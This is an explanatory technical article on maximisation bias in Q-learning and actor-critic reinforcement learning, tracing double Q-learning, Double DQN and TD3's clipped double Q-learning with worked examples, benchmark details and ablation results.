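# Overestimation in Q-learning, and whether regularised networks still need pessimistic targets

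## Action values, bootstrapped targets and actor-critic learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many of its methods descend from Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. They estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. These estimates are called Q-values, and the agent comes to favour the actions with the highest ones. In simulated robot control, where most experiments on this subject take place, neural networks compute the Q-values.

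Q-learning tends to overestimate action values. Since 2018 the usual remedy has been to train two networks and learn from the lower of their two estimates. Experiments since 2024 suggest that this may often be unnecessary. General constraints on a network, such as layer normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size), seem able to keep the estimates in range without deliberate pessimism. The practical question is whether an agent whose networks have such constraints still gains anything by learning from the lower estimate, or whether the average of the two works as well or better.

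### Returns and Q-values

At each time step the agent observes a state s, which for a simulated robot is a list of joint angles, velocities and similar readings. Its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, picks an action a, typically one number per motor. The environment responds with a reward r, a single number, and a next state s′. The return is the sum of all rewards from that moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

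return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end.

The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. The last clause matters. A Q-value always belongs to some policy, and when the policy changes, the true Q-values generally change with it. They obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, take as their starting point:

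Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here a′ is the action the policy picks in the next state, and E is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. The value of acting now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. True Q-values satisfy this equation everywhere, but estimates generally don't, so a learning algorithm adjusts the estimates to reduce the mismatch.

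### Learning from later estimates

The most direct way to estimate a Q-value is to let the agent act until the episode ends, add up the discounted rewards, and average the totals over many attempts. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes two drawbacks of this method. The return varies greatly between attempts because it is the sum of many random rewards, and the agent cannot learn until the episode ends.

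Temporal-difference learning needs only a single step. It takes the reward the agent has just observed, adds the discounted estimate for the next state, and treats the result as the training label for the current estimate. This label is the bootstrapped target:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the estimate for the next state is 50. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If the current estimate is 48, it is 2.5 below the target, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves it a tenth of the way, to 48.25. A neural network has no individual entry to adjust, so training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between estimate and target.

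A small example in Murphy's overview shows how information spreads under this rule. An agent moves along a row of three squares and receives a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end. The discount factor is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and each update replaces the estimate with its target. After the first episode, the estimate for moving forward is 1 in the last square and still 0 in the other two. It becomes 0.9 in the middle square after the second episode and 0.81 in the first square after the third. All three values are correct, and those for the first and middle squares were each computed from the estimate for the next square.

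Errors in the value estimates also pass into the targets. In the example with a target of 50.5, if the true value of the next state were 40 rather than 50, the correct target would be 40.6, so 9.9 of the 10 points of error would pass into the training label for the previous state. Only 1 point of the 50.5 is reward from the environment, and the other 49.5 come from the network's own estimate.

### From an explicit maximum to an actor

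The rule so far evaluates a policy without improving it. Q-learning does both at once by assuming that the agent will take the best-looking action next:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

Finding the maximum is easy when there are few actions. The deep Q-network (DQN), which became famous for playing Atari video games, has one output per joystick action, so the maximum is just the largest output. As *Reward Machines* (2020) notes, this design doesn't work in continuous control, where the number of possible actions is infinite. Even a coarse approximation leaves too many actions to compare. A simulated dog, one of the standard test robots, takes 38 numbers as its action, and allowing just three settings for each would give more than 10¹⁸ combinations to compare at every update.

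Actor-critic methods replace the search with a second network. The critic is the network that estimates Q-values. The actor is a network that receives a state and outputs an action, and its training consists of making the critic's rating of that action go up. This works because the critic is a differentiable function: one can compute how its estimate would change if each motor command were slightly larger or smaller. The chain rule carries those slopes back into the actor's weights. If the critic's estimate rises with more torque at the knee, the next update shifts the actor towards more torque at the knee. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) gives the actor's training loss in compact form as −Q(s, π(s)), averaged over stored states, where π(s) is the actor's output. The critic's target becomes

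y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

This formula contains no maximum, but the actor still learns to maximise the critic's estimates gradually, over thousands of small gradient steps, and still relies on those estimates being right. For this reason, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) observe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that such a method can be viewed both as an actor-critic algorithm and as approximate Q-learning.

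An actor that follows the critic's gradient may reach a local maximum instead of the action with the highest estimated value, and it may lag behind as the critic changes. The critic also differs from Q-learning in what it estimates. Q-learning estimates the value of the best possible behaviour, whereas this critic estimates the value of the actor's current policy. Checking the critic's accuracy therefore means comparing its estimates with the rewards that the current policy goes on to earn, even if that policy is poor.

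### DDPG and SAC

Almost everything that follows builds on two algorithms. The simpler is Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2015. Its actor outputs one action per state, and the agent adds random noise to that action while gathering data so that it tries alternatives.

DDPG took the replay buffer and the target network from DQN. The replay buffer stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Training draws random batches from it, so a single transition can be used in many updates and neighbouring moments do not dominate a batch. The target network is a slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the next-state estimate in the bootstrapped target. Without it, every update to the critic would immediately change the target the critic is trained to match. In a common version, each update sets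 the copy's weights to about 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the critic's, so the copy needs roughly 700 updates to close half the gap to a critic that is not changing.

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) has a random actor: for each state it outputs a probability distribution and draws the action from it. The algorithm maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out that distribution is. Haarnoja and colleagues write the bonus into the critic's target as well:

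y = r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

The added term is larger when the sampled action was less probable under the policy. The temperature α sets how much randomness counts relative to reward, and the algorithm adjusts it during training to keep the average entropy near a chosen level. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. In tests by Haarnoja and colleagues, DDPG made no progress on the simulated Ant and Humanoid robots, while SAC learned both. SAC also taught a real four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk from 160,000 steps of experience, or about two hours.

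This data efficiency depends on reusing stored transitions. The replay ratio measures that reuse as the number of gradient updates per environment step. A run of a million steps involves a million updates at a ratio of 1 and ten million at a ratio of 10, so each stored transition is used about ten times as often at the higher ratio. The agent gets more out of the same experience, but the critic also learns from its own estimates many more times before new data arrive.

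Some algorithms train more than two critics. A critic ensemble is a group of critics that start from different random weights and are trained in parallel. When they give an action widely different values, at least some of them must be far from the true value, so the spread of their estimates is a rough measure of uncertainty.

### The test suites

Researchers compare these algorithms on a few collections of simulated robot tasks. The oldest in regular use is Gym MuJoCo, a set of tasks from OpenAI's Gym library that run on the physics engine MuJoCo. Its robots include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the Ant and a Humanoid, and most of the tasks reward forward movement. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) notes that scores on different tasks lie on different scales and that papers rarely normalise them, so an average over tasks can mislead.

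*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by keeping rewards between 0 and 1 per step in every domain except one, a mathematical control problem outside the benchmark set. The running cheetah, for instance, earns a tenth of its forward speed in metres per second, up to a limit of 1. Evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps, so benchmark scores fall between 0 and 1,000. According to *dm_control* (2020), a score of 1,000 is usually out of reach, but any score below 800 can certainly be improved.

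The hard tasks in this suite are making a humanoid stand, walk or run, and making a dog stand, walk, trot or run. Much of the recent argument about value estimates depends on these tasks. Much of their difficulty comes from size, as shown by a comparison with simpler bodies and with the robot from HumanoidBench, a newer suite.

| Robot | Suite | Numbers per action | Numbers per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
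| Cheetah | DeepMind Control | 6 | 17 |
| Quadruped | DeepMind Control | 12 | 58 |
| Humanoid | DeepMind Control | 21 | 67 |
| Dog | DeepMind Control | 38 | 227 |
| Unitree H1, no hands | HumanoidBench | 19 | 51 |
| Unitree H1, two hands | HumanoidBench | 61 | 151 |

The dog's observation count differs slightly between sources. *Generative Actor-Critic with Soft Bridge Policies* (2026) lists 223 for its own experiments. The H1 figures exclude readings about surrounding objects.

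Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, built 27 tasks around a model of the H1, a commercially available humanoid robot. Twelve involve locomotion, such as climbing stairs or clearing hurdles, and 15 involve manipulation, such as unloading a truck. They tested four leading algorithms, including SAC, and all four fell short of the success threshold on most tasks. The researchers attributed much of this to the hands, which barely matter for walking but which the algorithms could not learn to ignore.

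Yu and colleagues introduced MetaWorld in *Meta-World* (2019). It consists of 50 manipulation tasks for a single robot arm, such as closing a door or picking up and placing an object. Algorithms are usually judged by success rate rather than total reward, but the critic still learns from the rewards. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that these rewards were changed without documentation. In an early version, the reward on one task reached about 1,200 per step, while in the second version rewards run from 0 to 10. The switch had large effects. PaCo, an algorithm for learning several tasks at once, had a success rate of 26.2% on a set of ten tasks under the old rewards and 73.6% under the new ones. McLean and colleagues think this is probably because critics fit values better when tasks share a similar reward scale. Success rates from different papers are comparable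 only if the papers used the same version of the rewards.

### Why no true value can exceed 100

The bounded rewards of the DeepMind Control Suite have a useful consequence. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, then the best conceivable return is a reward of 1 at every step forever:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

With a reward of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can have a true Q-value above 100. The Bellman equation gives the same limit, since 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Stopping the sum after 1,000 steps would lower the limit only to 99.996. In any case, the suite does not treat the end of an episode as the end of the task, so the target at the last step still includes an estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

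This ceiling differs from the maximum score of 1,000, which is the undiscounted sum of rewards. An agent that earns 0.8 at every step scores 800, but its true Q-values are about 80.

The ceiling depends on both the maximum reward and the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.995 would double it to 200. MetaWorld's current rewards have a maximum of 10, which gives a ceiling of 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.99. Gym MuJoCo has no common ceiling because its tasks have no common reward scale. SAC's critic counts future entropy bonuses along with reward, which can push its values somewhat above or below the discounted sum of rewards. Even so, estimates in the thousands are clearly too high when the ceiling is 100. An estimate below the ceiling can also be too high. For example, if the current policy will earn a discounted return of 40, an estimate of 90 is 50 too high.

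## How choosing by noisy estimates inflates values

Q-learning's target uses the critic's highest estimate for the next state. A critic in training is always somewhat wrong, and its highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. The target therefore tends to be too high even if the critic's errors are as often positive as negative, so the errors do not cancel out over many updates. This upward bias, which arises when the same noisy estimates both choose an action and value it, is called maximisation bias.

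### The maximum of several noisy values

Suppose the next state has two actions, each with a true value of 10, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but their maximum averages 10.5, because it is 9 only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and 11 otherwise.

The same effect appears with any number of actions and any errors εₐ that average zero:

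E[ max (Q(a) + εₐ) ] ≥ max Q(a)

The estimate for the truly best action equals max Q(a) on average. The maximum over all the estimates is never lower than that estimate, so on average it is at least max Q(a).

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the gap for a simple case. All n actions have the same true value, and their errors are independent and uniform between −e and e. The largest error lies below some number x only if all n errors do, which has probability ((x + e)/2e)ⁿ. The average of the largest error is then

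c = e (n − 1) / (n + 1)

The excess is zero with one action, because there is nothing to choose. It is a third of e with two actions and two thirds of e with five, and it approaches e as the number of actions grows. The target multiplies the excess by the discount factor γ.

Gaussian errors behave similarly but have no upper bound. For a single critic with true values of zero and independent noise of standard deviation s, the expected maximum is 0.56s with two actions, 1.54s with ten and 2.51s with a hundred.

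Overestimation does not require random noise. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, fitted a polynomial curve to each of ten actions whose true values were identical. They fitted each curve to exact true values, but at a slightly different set of states, so the curves disagreed between those states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates exceeded the true value. A more flexible polynomial, which passed through all its sample points, had larger errors between them and overestimated more.

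### From one target to a lasting bias

Bootstrapping passes the excess on to earlier states. Call one round of replacing estimates with their targets a backup, and suppose that every backup leaves fresh errors of the same size. Let b be the bias already in the estimates and c the excess that the maximum adds. The next target then has a bias of γ(b + c), and repeated backups bring b to the level at which it reproduces itself:

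b = γ(b + c), so b = γc / (1 − γ)

At a discount factor of 0.9 the bias settles at 9c. At 0.99 it settles at 99c. For the Gaussian example with s = 1 and γ = 0.99, where every true value is zero, the critic's average estimate grows like this:

| Backups | Two actions | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 35.4 | 96.6 |
| Limit | 55.9 | 152.3 |

With ten actions, errors of about one point lead to a value estimate of 152 for actions whose true value is zero. The maximum on the DeepMind Control tasks is 100.

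Evaluating a fixed policy avoids this bias because the policy picks its next action without regard to the critic's current errors. The estimate for that action therefore has a bias of b instead of b + c, and the equation becomes b = γb, whose only solution is zero. A bias of 50 left over from earlier training would fall below 1 after about 390 backups. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the accumulation in terms of the residual error that each update leaves. A learned value equals the expected discounted sum of future rewards minus future residuals. Residuals add variance even when they average zero, and they add up to a bias when they have a consistent sign. A fixed policy's values can still go badly wrong for other reasons, such as runaway growth caused by training the network.

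In *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) used a tiny environment with a table of values, and added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the next-state values before computing each target. When the target used the maximum, the estimates rose quickly and settled above the optimal values. When it used the average over the actor's own choices, the noise had little effect. The actor was still learning in the second case, so its policy was not strictly fixed, but the noise was new for every target, so the actor could not learn to favour actions whose values the noise had raised.

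### When inflated values mislead the agent

Overestimation does harm when it distorts the comparison between actions. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every value leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. It also doesn't affect an actor's training, because a constant does not change the critic's gradients. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, estimates of 60 and 59 still lead to the right choice, but estimates of 60 and 61 lead to the wrong one. In practice the excess varies with how many actions are nearly tied and how well the data cover them, and bootstrapping carries the distortion back to earlier states.

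Even a constant c can produce an uneven bias. Thrun and Schwartz considered tasks in which the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, where the episode ends. The action that enters the goal has no next state, so its value is exact. One step further back, the estimate contains one discounted excess, and two steps back it contains two. The bias therefore grows with distance from the goal, while the true values shrink by a factor of γ per step. If the overestimation is maximal at every step of the path, Thrun and Schwartz expect Q-learning to fail when

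γ > 1 / (1 + c)

With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.02, γ is above the threshold of 0.980. The action that enters the goal is worth 1. The action before it should be worth 0.99 but is estimated at 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, and the one before that is estimated at 1.0195 instead of 0.9801. The estimates rise with distance from the goal, so an agent that follows them goes the wrong way. At the threshold, the accumulated bias, γc / (1 − γ), equals the goal reward. With five actions, errors of no more than 3% of that reward are enough to produce an excess of 0.02.

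A lower discount factor reduces the accumulation, but it makes values far from the goal tiny, along with the differences between neighbouring states. Thrun and Schwartz worked out how accurate the estimates must be even if all the later values on the path are already correct. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, they expect failure at every discount factor once e exceeds 0.0094, or about 1% of the goal reward.

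They also trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle to a goal, using six kinds of function approximator. The most successful approximator, which predicted values from stored examples, failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. A weaker one often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no true value could exceed 1. These results fit the theory, but they don't show that overestimation alone caused the failures, since a high discount factor also lengthens the chain of estimates the agent has to learn.

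Two decades later, van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN on 49 Atari games and found overestimation in all of them. The agent played Pong optimally despite slightly inflated values. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, however, its scores fell as its estimates grew enormously. The timing alone doesn't show which caused which, but learning became much more stable when the researchers used separate networks to choose and to value the next action.

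Overestimation may also be useful. Omura and colleagues argue that early in training it leads the agent to try overrated actions, whose results then correct the estimates. Deliberate exploration methods similarly add a bonus to actions whose values are uncertain. Maximisation bias targets such actions less well. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that it appears only after an update, when the value seems certain, and can therefore hinder learning.

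### Why the textbook case is a worst case

The formula for c assumes that all actions are equally good. With two actions and Gaussian noise, the excess is 0.56s if they tie, 0.20s if one is better by s, and 0.05s if it is better by 2s. With bounded errors, the excess vanishes once the ranges of the estimates for the best and second-best actions no longer overlap. Thrun and Schwartz expected navigation to be close to the worst case, because many movements lead to similarly good places. They expected less bias in board games, where few moves are good.

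The formula also assumes independent errors. If a network overestimates every action in a state by the same amount, taking the maximum adds no further error. For tied actions with Gaussian errors, a correlation of 0.9 between the errors cuts the bias to about a third of its value under independence. In robot control, slightly different torques have nearly equal values, which tends to increase the bias. But a single smooth network estimates all of these values, so the errors for neighbouring torques tend to be correlated, which reduces it.

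Errors need not be independent to cause some bias, however. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if m actions have equal true values, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the maximum estimate is too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)). For C = 1, this lower limit is 1 with two actions and 1/3 with ten. It falls as actions are added because it describes the arrangement of errors that produces the least bias. With ten actions, that arrangement has nine estimates 1/3 too high and one 3 too low. In the researchers' simulations with independent Gaussian errors, the bias rose with the number of actions.

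The limit of 99c requires errors that never shrink. Q-learning with a table of values converges to the true values if its learning rate falls suitably, because the noise averages out. A constant learning rate leaves some bias. *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) proves that this bias is proportional to the square root of the learning rate if the update rule has a kink at the true values, and to the learning rate itself if the rule is smooth. A maximum has a kink where the best actions tie, so a learning rate a hundred times smaller then reduces the bias only tenfold. Averaging successive estimates does not remove the bias, according to *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024).

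Relaxing the worst-case assumptions shrinks the bias but does not reverse its direction. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) shows that if the initial errors average zero, the expected error is never negative afterwards. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derived separate upper limits on positive and negative errors over time, and the limit for positive errors can decay more slowly. This difference is only indirect evidence about the errors themselves, but in a standard textbook example, the positive errors did stay larger for longer when averaged over ten runs.

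### An actor in place of the maximum

In DDPG, the actor replaces the maximum, and it also tends to select actions whose values the critic overestimates. Suppose the true value is flat around the actor's current action, but the critic's slope there is wrongly +1 or −1 with equal probability. The actor moves its action by 0.1 in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. In both cases, the estimate is 0.1 higher at the new action, while the true value is unchanged.

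Fujimoto and colleagues gave a proof of this effect in the paper that introduced TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG), their successor to DDPG. The proof compares two small updates of the same actor. One follows the critic's slope and produces the actual new actor. The other follows the slope of the true value function, which no real agent has, and produces an ideal new actor. Write C for the critic's average estimate of an actor's actions and T for their average true value. The argument has three parts:

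- C(actual) ≥ C(ideal), because the actual update takes the direction in which the critic's estimate rises fastest.
- T(ideal) ≥ T(actual), because the ideal update takes the direction in which the true value rises fastest.
- C(ideal) ≥ T(ideal), by assumption: the critic is not already too low for the ideal actor's actions.

Together they give C(actual) ≥ C(ideal) ≥ T(ideal) ≥ T(actual), so the critic's estimate for the new actor's actions is at least as high as their true value.

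The step has to be small because a slope approximates a function only near the point where it is measured. The proof doesn't specify how small, which depends on how sharply the two functions curve. Actors do learn in small steps, so the premise is plausible, but a small step also means a small excess. For a step of length α, the two updates produce a gap of roughly α(g + h)(1 − cos θ), where g and h are the steepness of the critic and of the true value function, and θ is the angle between their slopes. The gap is zero when the two slopes point in the same direction, even if the critic's values are wrong.

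Normalising the gradients makes the two updates equally long. Without it, a nearly flat critic would produce a very short update, and might then assign a higher value to the ideal actor only because that actor had moved further. Fujimoto and colleagues cover unnormalised gradients separately, under the stricter condition that the critic is exactly right on average along the first stretch of the ideal update. Real training matches neither version exactly, because the Adam optimiser they used rescales the step for each weight individually.

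The assumption that the critic's estimates are not already too low is the easiest to violate. On tasks with positive rewards, a new network's outputs are near zero and therefore too low, and a critic's estimates can also lag behind as the actor improves. If an estimate is 5 too low and an update adds an excess of 0.1, it is still 4.9 too low. The actor's choice still pushes the error upwards, but the proof no longer guarantees an overestimate.

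T is the value of taking the new actor's action once and following the old actor from then on. Value bias, the usual measure of a critic's accuracy, compares the estimate with the return from following the new actor throughout. If the update improved the actor, that return is higher than T, so even when every premise holds, some or all of the estimate's excess over T may not show up as value bias.

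The proof establishes a direction but no size. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, derived an upper limit for a single backup. The analysis replaces the maximum with a soft maximum, a smooth function of all the estimates that approaches the ordinary maximum as a temperature τ falls to zero. It assumes that the critic's errors are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution with variance σ². The excess is then at most

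γσ² / (2τ)

where σ² is the largest such variance among the actions in the next state, averaged over possible next states. The derivation is sound, and it needs neither tied actions nor independent errors. Its weakness is that the limit grows without bound as τ approaches zero. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.99 it is about 0.5 at a temperature of 1 and about 5 at a temperature of 0.1. Ten tied actions with Gaussian errors produce an excess of only 1.5 even under the ordinary maximum. A low temperature represents an actor that exploits the critic thoroughly, which Özalp associates with a high learning rate for the actor. Since τ is not a setting that one can read off a real agent, the formula is more useful for showing what drives the excess than for predicting it.

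The bias can be large in practice. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on Hopper and Walker2d and compared its average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were clearly too high on both tasks. They also varied how quickly the target network followed the critic on Hopper. With a fixed policy, the estimates converged to similar values at every speed, even with no delay, but when the actor kept learning from the critic, fast-moving targets made them diverge. The actor's choices were therefore necessary for the divergence in this test, but the result does not show how much of the growth was maximisation bias rather than unstable training set off by those choices.

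## Clipped double Q-learning and the evidence for it

The first remedy for maximisation bias kept two sets of estimates, one for choosing the next action and one for valuing it. It worked in small problems and helped on Atari games, but it removed only part of the bias when an actor chose the actions. In 2018 Fujimoto and colleagues proposed learning from the lower of two estimates instead. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, describes their rule as widely used in actor-critic algorithms.

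### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), gave the agent two tables of Q-values, A and B. For each new transition the agent picks one table at random to update. If it picks A, it looks up the best next action in A but takes that action's value from B:

y = r + γ Q_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a)

When it picks B, the tables swap roles. Each transition trains only one table, so the chance errors in A are largely unrelated to those in B. If A overrates an action by chance, B's value for that action is still right on average.

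In the earlier example, two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is 1 too high or 1 too low. The maximum averages 10.5, whereas the double estimate, which is B's value for the action that A ranks first, averages 10. If the second action is worth only 9, A ranks it first a quarter of the time, so the double estimate averages 9.75, while the ordinary maximum averages 10.25. Van Hasselt proved in general that the double estimate never exceeds the true maximum on average, and that it falls below the true maximum whenever A has some chance of ranking an inferior action first.

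In a test on roulette, the agent could place one of 170 bets, which lose about 5 cents per dollar on average, or walk away for a payoff of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning's estimated values for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced the estimates to about $9.60. Double Q-learning converged much faster and did not significantly underestimate the values.

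In a second test, on a small grid, each step earned −12 or +10 at random and reaching the goal earned 5. Double Q-learning ranked the actions better than Q-learning and collected much more reward, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly more accurate.

### Double DQN and a more faithful version

Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted double Q-learning to deep networks without training a second network. Their Double DQN uses the current network to choose the next action and the target network to value it. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score over 49 Atari games was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN, with settings tuned for DQN. The effect varied by game, with the score rising from 233% to 617% on Road Runner and falling from 63% to 21% on Centipede.

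The target network is an older copy of the current network, so the two share many errors. Immediately after copying, they are identical and the target is the same as in ordinary DQN, so van Hasselt and colleagues also tested a tuned version that copied the network every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, restored the original scheme. Their agent trains two Q-functions, each on its own random batches, and each function's target takes its value from the other function. The two share every layer except the last. On 57 Atari games, with five runs per game, Double DQN still overestimated in every game but one. The restored scheme overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and performed better in 47, and its aggregate score was 31% higher.

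Separating the two Q-functions more fully reduced overestimation further but did not raise scores. With two separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Adding separate replay buffers, so that no transition trained both networks, lowered the estimates again and substantially harmed performance. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that shared layers help the two functions learn useful features, and that training on separate data requires each network to generalise more. Independent estimates therefore have a drawback in deep learning that they did not have in van Hasselt's tabular setting.

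### Why both schemes fell short with an actor

Fujimoto and colleagues adapted both schemes to actor-critic learning. In their version of Double DQN, the current actor proposes the next action and the target critic, written Q′, values it:

y = r + γ Q′(s′, π(s′))

An actor changes slowly, so the current networks and their target copies stayed too similar for one to correct the other. The overestimation was about as large as in DDPG.

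Their version of Double Q-learning has two actors and two critics. The first actor learns to maximise the first critic, and the second actor the second critic. Each critic's target takes its value from the other critic:

y₁ = r + γ Q₂′(s′, π₁(s′))

y₂ = r + γ Q₁′(s′, π₂(s′))

This reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it. Both critics learn from the same replay buffer, and each supplies the other's targets, so their errors are related. In some states, Q₂ gives the first actor's action an even higher value than Q₁ does. Q₁'s value is probably already too high, because the first actor is trained to choose actions with high Q₁ values, so switching to Q₂ makes the overestimation worse in those states.

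### The minimum target

Clipped double Q-learning solves this problem by using Q₁ as a cap on Q₂:

y = r + γ min( Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′) )

The target is the same as with a single critic unless Q₂ is lower than Q₁, in which case it uses Q₂, as Double Q-learning would. For example, if the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, Q₁ is 50 and Q₂ is 44, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 44 = 44.56, compared with 50.5 with Q₁ alone.

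To save computation, Fujimoto and colleagues kept a single actor, which follows the slope of Q₁, and trained both critics on the same target. This departs considerably from van Hasselt's scheme because, as Nagarajan and colleagues point out, both critics evaluate the same action, learn from the same batches and move towards the same number. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) argues that identical targets limit what the second critic can contribute, and recommends returning to two actors.

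The minimum can correct only errors on which the critics disagree. The table illustrates this with the Gaussian example from the previous section, in which ten actions each have a true value of zero and each critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1. It gives the average value that enters the target, before discounting, for different correlations between the two critics' errors. In the last column, a fixed policy picks the action without regard to either critic.

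| Correlation between critics | One critic | Double Q-learning | Minimum | Minimum, fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.67 | −0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.28 | −0.18 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 |

With independent critics, Double Q-learning removes the bias and the minimum adds a slight underestimate. With closely related critics, both methods leave most of the bias, though the minimum leaves less. At a discount factor of 0.99, repeated backups can multiply a difference of 0.1 per target by up to 99. A fixed policy has no maximisation bias to offset, so the minimum can only push the estimate down. A real actor improves its actions in small steps and exploits errors less thoroughly than a search over ten actions, so its targets probably fall between the last two columns.

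Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the rule converges to the true optimal values when the agent stores its estimates in a table, visits every state and action infinitely often and lowers its learning rate suitably. The proof relies on both estimates moving towards the same target, so each update multiplies the gap between them by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the gap falls below 1% of its original size after 44 updates. The minimum then hardly differs from either estimate, and the rule approaches ordinary Q-learning. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, where two critics with different starting weights can go on disagreeing about actions that the data cover poorly.

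The expected minimum of the two critics' estimates falls as their errors grow, so the target favours states where those errors are small. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this side effect useful. The actor tends towards familiar states, which makes its updates safer, but it also explores less, as later researchers objected.

### TD3 step by step

TD3 makes two further changes to DDPG. The first is to update the actor only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critics time to reduce their errors. An actor that follows an inaccurate critic moves to worse actions, and the inflated values of those actions then feed into the next targets. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to reduce the errors further, but they trained the critics only once per environment step, so a longer delay would have left the actor with too little training.

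The second change, target policy smoothing, addresses narrow peaks in the critic. An actor that outputs a single action per state can converge to one whose value the critic overestimates, even if the critic's estimates for all the neighbouring actions are much lower. TD3 adds a little random noise to the next action before estimating its value. Over many batches, the target approximates an average over nearby actions, so a narrow peak has little effect on it.

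A full cycle of the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The agent takes the actor's action plus exploration noise and stores the transition.
2. It draws 100 stored transitions at random.
3. For each next state, the target actor proposes an action. The agent adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, limited to between −0.5 and 0.5.
4. Both target critics value the resulting action, and the lower value goes into the target.
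5. Both critics take a gradient step towards that target.
6. On every second cycle, the actor takes a step up the first critic's slope, and all target networks move 0.5% of the way towards the networks they copy.

SAC took over the minimum soon afterwards. It needs no separate smoothing step, because its actor already draws actions at random.

### The 2018 tests

Fujimoto and colleagues tested TD3 on seven Gym MuJoCo tasks, with ten random seeds per task and a million environment steps per run. TD3 matched or outperformed DDPG and four other algorithms on every task. One of the four was an early version of SAC that did not yet use the minimum of two critics' estimates. They trained it with one update per step, whereas its developers had used four. Clipping greatly reduced overestimation on Hopper and Walker2d, where DDPG's estimates had been clearly too high.

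The ablations are more informative about the effect of taking the minimum. They remove one part of TD3 at a time, replace clipping with one of the older schemes, or add only clipping to the re-tuned DDPG that TD3 builds on. The numbers are average returns at the end of training.

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without clipping | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
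| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Double Q-learning instead of clipping | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN instead of clipping | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Re-tuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
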